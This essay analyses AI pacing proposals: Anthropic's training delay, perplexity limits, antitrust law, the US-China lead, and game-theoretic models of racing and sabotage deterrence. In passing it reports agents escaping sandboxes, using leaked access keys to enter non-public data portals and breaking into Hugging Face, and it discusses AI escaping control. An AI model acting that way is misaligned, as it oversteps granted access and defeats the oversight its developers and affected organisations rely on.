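Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it first wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

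*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for training. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

A delay of this kind is easy to announce and fairly easy for an evaluator to check, but researchers can still improve the existing model and look for better training methods in the meantime. When the postponed run begins, it will benefit from whatever they have found. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

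That estimate doesn't contradict Amodei, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from its next model and still reach a given level of capability almost as early. Stronger security around the weights is worth having even if it delays nothing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. Moving them could slow the company more than postponing the run, depending on how many people move and for how long.

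### Limits on perplexity

The shared limits that OpenAI proposes would rely on perplexity, which measures only the first of the two main stages of training a language model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results.

At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the correct token gets probability *p*, the loss at that point is −log *p*. The pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text the model hasn't seen, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

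Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for industry-wide limits on AI models. Developers would promise not to pass a common limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. Pachocki believes that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict and that later techniques mainly harness it. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) published OpenAI's scores on 22 November, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. On the logarithmic scale, the scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

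Altman and Brockman backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would loosen the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. But Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

A pretraining limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have done very little to slow OpenAI down before 2026. Citing OpenAI's own figures, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress in between came from reinforcement learning and other later stages. The limit would have more effect today, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

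Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit. His examples appear in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

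Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by training a model so that its loss looks worse but its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives a probability of zero to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, and could briefly retrain a model they suspected to bring out hidden abilities. They would have more trouble with a company that had an ordinary technical reason for changing how it divides text into tokens.

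A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

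The AI Futures Project shares many of these concerns but still supports the limit. Larsen and colleagues think an incomplete limit is better than none, because companies could add to it later. But they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce an AI that fully automates AI research. If they're right, a perplexity limit by itself would not prevent the runaway improvement that most worries its supporters.

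### How much time the methods would buy

The AI Futures Project used its own model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the delay from three of these measures. Lifland reports the delays for two milestones: an AI as good as the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
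|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| One training run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days (for "dangerous capabilities" in general) | – |

In the first two rows, the delay to the first milestone is roughly as long as the waiting period, and the delay to the second is nearly twice as long. This makes sense if the lost time adds up from one generation of models to the next.

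The estimates for waiting periods rest on some generous assumptions. For the longer period, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027, but Congress is unlikely to pass such a law within weeks. Lifland also assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models. The 14-day figures assume that the developer follows the rule throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

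Each figure is also the median of a wide range of simulated outcomes. The results depend on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody knows well. If AI helps less than the AI Futures Project expects, a waiting period would buy less time, because researchers would lose less by working with an older model. The comparison between the rows is probably more reliable than any single number, and it shows that slowing the use of AI in research buys far more time than postponing one training run.

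Even the most favourable figure, five months, is less than half the shortest delay Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. To gain a year or two from waiting periods, an agency would have to make them much longer or combine them with other limits. Compute caps and perplexity limits don't have comparable figures, because the delay depends on how strict the limit is and how long it lasts.

Some of the time gained might also be lost once the rules end, because developers could draw on a store of unused progress, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. During a waiting period, the overhang is a finished model that the developer could start using immediately. Under a compute cap, it is chips that the developer could switch back to capability research. Under a perplexity limit, it is better training methods that researchers keep finding but aren't yet allowed to use at full scale. Thieves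 could also steal those methods and give them to a developer that never accepted the limit.

Delay still has value despite an overhang, because six months of alignment research remain useful even if capabilities later catch up with the old trend. But the catch-up could be dangerous if it brings several generations of progress within a few weeks, so lifting a limit gradually would be safer.

### Antitrust law

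American AI companies that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their products more slowly could look like an agreement of that kind. Courts may not accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

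Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Without a waiver, customers might sue, perhaps arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

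Such customers would have to show that the companies had an agreement. Several executives expressing similar opinions is weak evidence of one, especially since their companies kept releasing models quickly that autumn. The risk of a suit could still discourage the detailed talks that a shared limit would require, because companies that lose an antitrust case must pay three times the damage they caused.

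An antitrust exemption would let companies legally discuss how fast to develop AI, but they could also use those meetings to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Regulators could instead publish guidance on which talks the government considers acceptable, but customers could still sue the companies.

Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to delay its own training run, and Kaplan says developers could adopt Pachocki's limits individually. But a company acting alone has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. A law setting the same limit for everyone would provide that assurance without a private agreement, and companies can generally lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules.

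## Can the leader slow down alone and stay ahead?

An American law could hold every American company to the same pace, but it couldn't bind Chinese ones. President Trump raised this objection two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said he wanted the United States to keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*) and called the slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

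Other leading Republicans were more measured. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters reports from the same week. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought AI companies should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead. Johnson was rejecting a halt, which Amodei had not asked for. Bessent's position allows for a slower pace if the US stays ahead. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too.

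In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan would hurt both efforts, because a developer can't withdraw a model that anyone can download. Leavy thinks China is already winning the open-weight contest, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Leavy's point about Amodei's safeguards is fair, but the leading American companies mostly kept their weights private long before anyone proposed a slowdown.

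The Chinese commentators Qi quotes are hostile to the plan, partly because Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says American companies want to stop competitors from catching up, and predicts that none of them will really slow down.

### Spending the lead

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and reaches each new level of capability two to five months late, roughly the delay the AI Futures Project expects from waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. If China keeps to its old pace, the lead shrinks to two to five months. If the starting lead is six to nine months, the remaining lead could be between one and seven months.

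Short delays therefore seem unlikely to lose the leader its position. *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a forum post, argues that a one-month slowdown wouldn't risk the lead. A reply to the post notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on the Epoch index, a score GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April, exactly six months earlier.

The extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the United States' seven-month lead. A twelve-month delay would leave the country five months behind, and even at half speed it would lose its whole lead in fourteen months.

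A month of delay also gives up more progress once AI is speeding up research. If research moves at five times the old pace, cutting a lead from seven months to two gives up 25 months of progress at the old pace. By this calculation, the objection is much weaker against waiting periods of a few months than against the longer delays that would do most for safety. This assumes that nothing goes wrong at full speed and that China's pace doesn't depend on America's.

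### What haste cost OpenAI

OpenAI lost time in 2026 even though no law required it to slow down. It paused training in August and again in September because its agents had escaped, and at the end of September it cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set at least this one company back by weeks to months.

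Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had also used access keys they found online to pull US census data and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack argues that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and prove no slower than rushing. Rao (2026) puts the same idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

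Avoiding accidents can justify only a limited slowdown. If a company at full speed loses two months a year to accidents, a company that has none can get just as far at about 83% of full speed, but not at half speed. A slower company might also have accidents.

OpenAI stayed in the leading group despite the interruptions. In November, Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world, behind Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI might have been first without the pauses, so on that ranking they lowered its position by one place at most, and no Chinese company ranked above it. But this is only one company over a few months, and its American competitors kept going while it stopped, whereas a national slowdown would hold all of them back at once.

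### Would China slow down too?

Many people who fear losing the lead also believe that Chinese developers progress largely by copying American models. *America First*, an essay responding to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, points out that these views are in tension, because if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slowing American companies might slow both countries without a treaty. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) gives the same reason for starting with a domestic law. It argues that Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

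A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a share *c* of China's progress comes from following American models, and the rest comes from its own research, which carries on regardless. If the United States delays itself by *D* months, China falls behind its old schedule by *c* × *D* months, so the American lead shrinks by only (1 − *c*) × *D*. Starting from seven months:

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American models | After a 5-month American delay | After a 12-month American delay |
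|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months ahead | 5 months behind |
| Half | 4.5 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| All | 7 months ahead | 7 months ahead |

With a 12-month delay, the United States stays ahead if copying accounts for more than about 42% of Chinese progress. With a 24-month delay, that threshold rises to about 71%. The formula underestimates the risk of long delays, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader and depends more on its own research.

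josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, maintains that game theory rules out a unilateral slowdown. That is right if China is doing its own research at America's pace, but much less clear if it is mostly following.

Nobody has measured how much of each foreign release depends on the public abilities of American models. *America First* proposes doing so, but it offers little more than a few social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate, and admits that its case is speculation. It also acknowledges that Chinese developers have invented techniques that American companies now use.

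DeepSeek's MLA reduces the memory a model needs while it writes, and its GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that such inventions narrow the gap only if they help developers with little compute much more than those with a lot. If both benefit equally, a developer with ten times as much compute keeps the same advantage.

*America First* also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing research internally. This would give Chinese developers less to copy and might preserve the lead, but it would do little for safety, because internal models can also cause harm. OpenAI blamed an internal model for the Hugging Face break-in.

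### Securing the lead

The United States could lose more of its lead through the theft of a model than through a deliberate delay. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a security startup, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. If a startup could do that, an intelligence agency could presumably do more. Harjas concludes that building more advanced models makes no sense until American companies can withstand attacks by a state.

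If there were a 50% chance that China would steal the best American model, and a theft would wipe out a seven-month American lead, the expected lead would be 3.5 months. If the United States spent two months on security and lowered the chance of theft to 20%, it would have an 80% chance of keeping a five-month lead, so the expected lead would be four months. Slowing down would therefore increase its expected lead by half a month.

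These percentages are invented, and the result holds only for short delays. A five-month delay leaves at most two months of lead even if security becomes perfect. Companies could improve security without slowing down by spending more on it. But some precautions restrict who can handle the weights and how, which takes up researchers' time.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, adds that secure data centres keep spies out and stop hostile AI from escaping. Spending on them therefore helps a country both stay ahead and improve safety.

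### The case for relying on compute

Parrack goes further, arguing that the United States could slow its research and still keep or even extend its lead. Companies would continue to deploy models while a limit, such as a cap on compute, slowed their research. Parrack takes the safety case for slowing down as given and considers only national security.

Parrack starts from America's lead in compute. A rival that steals a model can gain months overnight, but it can't copy chips. By Parrack's count, China has about a ninth of America's compute. Even if China's compute doubled every nine months, as the world's does, it would take more than two years to reach the amount America has now.

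Parrack thinks a leading American developer's 3.5-fold compute advantage over a Chinese counterpart may make its research about 1.9 times as fast, if both have equally capable models.

The increase in speed is smaller than the increase in compute because extra chips shorten only some of the work. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once and run more copies of an AI researcher. But it still has to wait for one experiment to finish before using the result to design the next. Some of the extra experiments will also duplicate each other or test worse ideas.

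A worked example gives about the same figure as Parrack's. Suppose a project takes a Chinese developer twelve months, including four months of steps that more chips can't shorten. A developer with 3.5 times the compute would cut the other eight months to 2.3 and finish in 6.3 months, which is 1.9 times as fast. If six of the twelve months couldn't be shortened, it would be about 1.6 times as fast.

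An American developer could then give up part of this advantage without falling behind. Parrack suggests that it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own compute, or use twice as much compute as China and still extend its lead. The remaining compute could go to safety and security.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap that can be used to test this. In their example, a company initially spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (runaway recursive self-improvement) by about a year. The table combines their example with Parrack's ratio and the twelve-month project above, assuming a Chinese developer also spends 64% of its compute on such research.

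| American developer's share for capability research | Research compute, compared with its Chinese counterpart | Research speed, compared with its Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 37% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 18% | Equal | Equal |
| 15% | 0.8 times | 0.9 times |

Under the 15% cap, American research would be slightly slower than Chinese research, and the United States would lose about a month and a half of its lead for each year the cap lasted. The earlier arithmetic, in which a one-year delay turned a seven-month lead into a deficit, gave a larger loss because it assumed China would advance at America's full speed. Parrack expects China to be much slower when it relies on its own compute.

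So far, the gap between the United States and China has grown little, if at all. If American research were 1.9 times as fast and nothing leaked, the gap would grow by nearly six months every year. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which is also a longer lead than the United States has.

If copying explains the difference, the slowdown would slow China too, and Parrack's conclusion still holds. If Chinese developers are simply more efficient, or have more chips than anyone has counted, the real advantage is below 1.9 and a strict cap would eliminate the lead. Parrack can reply that past gaps are a poor guide, because compute speeds up research more as AI does more of it.

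A developer can also use the compute it takes out of research for other things. Even if the two countries' models became equally good, Parrack expects the United States to be able to run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China for everything else, or 15 times as much if three American companies each matched China separately. RAND argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute also limits China's ability to supply AI services abroad.

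This answers part of Leavy's complaint, since the United States could serve far more foreign customers while its research slowed. But those customers would have to want the models, and having chips doesn't make an army or a civil service good at using them.

### Could the compute advantage fail?

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. The ratio of 3.5 compares one American developer with one Chinese developer, so it is of little use for judging a single national project. An American company has more compute than all of China only if its Chinese counterpart holds more than about 29% of the Chinese total. That is far from certain, because dozens of Chinese developers share the country's chips.

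Parrack also claims that each American frontier company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.5-to-1 ratio between an American company's compute and its Chinese counterpart's. If a quarter of the American company's compute equalled half of China's, the Chinese counterpart would have to hold 57% of all Chinese compute.

For Beijing to pool compute, Chinese companies would have to give up chips they use to serve customers, and researchers would have to make different kinds of chips in distant data centres work together. The United States would still have far more compute in total, and could respond by letting its own companies pool theirs. Chinese pooling is therefore most dangerous if American antitrust law prevents that response and Washington is slow to change the law.

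A failure of export controls would do more damage because it would shrink the national advantage itself. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips to China. If years of such sales cut the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute from nine to two, and the ratio between individual companies fell in proportion, an American developer would have about 0.8 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and so no compute lead to give up by slowing down.

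By comparison, Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety bills debated in 2025 would raise training costs by 1–2%, reducing a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. Those bills mostly required disclosure and testing, so the estimate doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown, but it does show that a government worried about its lead should worry about chip sales first. Some prominent opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, have supported looser limits on chip exports.

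Export controls could be tightened or loosened. In *Why America Wins*, from 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and expected the White House to tighten them as it took the race more seriously. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes Washington as choosing between a deal with China and strict enforcement, but thinks a middle path is more likely. If a slowdown depends on the controls, the United States could at least make it conditional on them. Chips take time to make, ship and install, so the United States would probably have some warning that its advantage was shrinking and could loosen its cap.

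The United States might also lose its lead by accident, because it doesn't know exactly how large the lead is. If the lead is three months and the country delays itself by five, it ends up two months behind. One proposal by Lifland and colleagues would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training. A Chinese developer seven months behind could then do its research with a better model than any American company was allowed to use.

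Early on, a mistake like this would be fairly easy to correct. If American research can run 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the United States could make up a two-month deficit in a little over two months after lifting its limits. It couldn't do so if China already had models that made Chinese research five times faster. A slowdown is therefore easiest to reverse before recursive self-improvement takes off, although by Amodei's reasoning alignment researchers learn more from the more capable models that come later.

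## Is racing in the interest of a state that expects to win?

Even if the United States can slow down without losing its lead, its government may not want to. The usual argument for racing is that going faster is better whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States can build the most powerful AI alone and gain enormous power. If China races, the United States has to race too, or China will gain that power.

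This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) puts the argument into numbers before criticising it. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's table is the same with the countries swapped.

| | China holds back | China races |
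|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races | 4 | 2 |

A country is racing, in the narrow sense used here, if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. A country that caps its own research and stays ahead because of its chips is competing but not racing.

### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think three of the four numbers are wrong. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers. They fear that AI will escape control, that its owners will misuse it, that a rival will start a war to stop the project, or that rapid changes will break down society. People might also gradually hand over power to AI systems, even if each system does what its users ask. Alignment research deals directly only with AI escaping control. The other dangers require laws, treaties and institutions,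 which take time.

Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers learn more from more capable models, as Amodei also believes. But if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may gain less than it hopes. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival with today's models, but not one whose models are only a step behind. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, since countries that cooperate can reduce the risks and are less likely to fight.

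| Outcome | Original value | After adding the risks | After shrinking the prize | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

After the first two changes, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. Only the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint, gives a country a positive reason to hold back, and that higher value depends on cooperation the two countries would first have to achieve.

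With the final numbers, each country wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. If the chance that the rival holds back is *p*, a country's expected payoff is 5*p* from holding back and 1 + 2*p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so one third isn't an estimate of how much trust the real countries need.

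They also argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, an effect the tables leave out. This could justify restraint even with the original payoffs. Suppose China has an 80% chance of holding back if the United States does, but only a 10% chance if the United States races. Holding back is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while racing is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. If China's choice doesn't depend on America's, racing is better again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

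### The Manhattan Trap

Another criticism of racing starts from the racers' own assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that if all of this is true, racing could lead to war, loss of control or dictatorship.

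A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. The leader can't count on the rival failing to understand the threat, because such a rival wouldn't be racing. The data centres would also be too large to hide, so the leader couldn't keep the project secret. The rival might hold off if it still thought it could win, but it would think so only in a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Better security against spies would give the rival more reason to attack, because it could no longer steal the leader's work.

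If the AI escaped control, the country that built it would face something that can defeat any army. Katzke and Futerman also think only a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, because rivals would match slower progress or interfere with it. A fast jump would leave people little time to work out how to control the AI. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own legislature, courts and voters as over foreign armies.

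This shows that the danger grows with the strategic advantage, but not that it outweighs the advantage. An army strong enough to conquer a neighbour is usually strong enough to overthrow its own government, yet most armies don't. Whether an AI would try to escape control depends on its goals, and its ability to do so depends partly on what its developers let it do. A country might also gain its advantage from things AI had designed, such as sensors that find submarines, without putting any AI in charge of weapons. So AI could be strategically valuable and still controllable. But the developer would have to make sure it was controllable while its capabilities were increasing very quickly and a rival was close behind or threatening to attack.

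The trap also applies only to states that expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other countries could probably keep up militarily. A government that wants better cyber tools or more exports can still gain from being ahead.

Even a government that accepts the whole argument might race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control or dominate America. A government that thinks domination is as bad as extinction will choose the 10% risk and build. But the example leaves out war. If racing also brought a 12% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be about 21%, and holding back would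 be slightly safer.

Katzke and Futerman would rather reduce the 20% through an agreement with China. They value mutual restraint at 10 for each country and a mutual race at 1. If only one country races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these values, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too, compared with 33% in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table. The difference comes mostly from how highly each pair of authors values mutual restraint, a judgement nobody has tested.

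### Would a rival really go to war?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are more cautious about predicting war, and give several reasons why a government might not attack. It may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyber attacks might not stop a large AI programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country over research that seems harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

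They worry more than Katzke and Futerman about war by mistake. Governments can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capability, and tests of it are often misleading, so two countries could both enter a crisis expecting to win. One might not know that the other had already broken into its military networks. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide, and a weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might let machines make launch decisions. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Taiwan's chip factories could make it an even more dangerous source of conflict.

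Rendall and colleagues also point out that the country that starts a race may lose it. If the United States starts one with a lead of six to nine months, China could respond by putting far more money and chips into frontier AI than it does now.

### The threat of sabotage

A rival can stop an AI project without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would try to sabotage another's AI project rather than let it use AI to dominate them. The sabotage would start with covert operations to spoil training runs and, if necessary, escalate to physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If this deterrence works, racing for superintelligence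 is pointless, because rivals will disable the project before it succeeds.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of AI deterrence. They argue that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so governments should turn those threats into stable deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, for example, that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

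Detection is the most basic difficulty. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to track each other's progress than the plan's supporters admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show when researchers have found a better algorithm. Even OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a foreign government would usually know less about a company's models than the company does.

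Deterrence also needs a red line, a forbidden step that both sides recognise. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability. But developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it, and a rival can't run the tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of superintelligence, raises similar objections in *Refining MAIM* and doubts that the threats would be credible. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it or may be unable to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence was more stable because these things were clearer.

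The security that would protect America's lead from theft could also make deterrence more dangerous. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, AI projects would need enough security to keep their models away from criminals and terrorists, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and sabotage the projects. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if cyber attacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden model there.

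Sabotage would also only buy time. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers train dangerous models without huge data centres, so a rival would have more and more places to watch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether this kind of deterrence or an open race is more likely to end in nuclear war. Unreliable deterrence may be the worst kind for a country deciding whether to race, because it can fail to discourage the race and still lead to an attack.

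### When a moratorium becomes the better choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) calculates when a country would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Both face a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced, and no such risk if the winner paused. Pausing slows a country down but doesn't stop it from eventually building superintelligence, so it is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban.

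Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* is the harm from uncontrolled AI. If *W* is 1 and *C* is 2, the gap between losing and a catastrophe is twice the gap between winning and losing.

Take two equally capable countries, with *W* at 1 and technological uncertainty at 0.1, which means that a small advantage in speed matters a great deal. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is

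0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

When *C* is 1, this comes to 0.57, so racing is better than a mutual pause. When *C* is 3, it comes to 0.33, so pausing is better. Pausing becomes the better choice when *C* rises above about 1.6.

A country whose rival races is much less willing to pause. Pausing would leave it with only an 18% chance of winning, and it would still suffer if the rival's AI caused a catastrophe. It prefers to pause alone only if *C* is above 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country wants to do whatever the other does, as in a trust dilemma.

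Now suppose one country has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give very different turning points for the two countries:

| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal countries | If *C* is above 1.6 | If *C* is above 8.9 |
| Leader | Always | If *C* is above 1.4 |
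| Follower | If *C* is above 3.6 | If *C* is above 16.4 |

In this model, expecting to win is a reason to pause. If the follower pauses, racing raises the leader's chance of winning only from 88% to 97%, which isn't worth a 15% risk of catastrophe. The follower has much more to gain from racing, which can raise its chance from 12% to 38%.

But the leader's restraint doesn't guarantee a moratorium. If *C* is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader still has a 62% chance of winning, and the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. Both countries pause only if *C* is above 3.6, so the main obstacle to a moratorium is the follower.

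These turning points depend on the assumptions. For two equal countries, the point at which they prefer a mutual pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because racing then improves a country's chances less. If pausing left a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of none, the turning point would rise to about 2.

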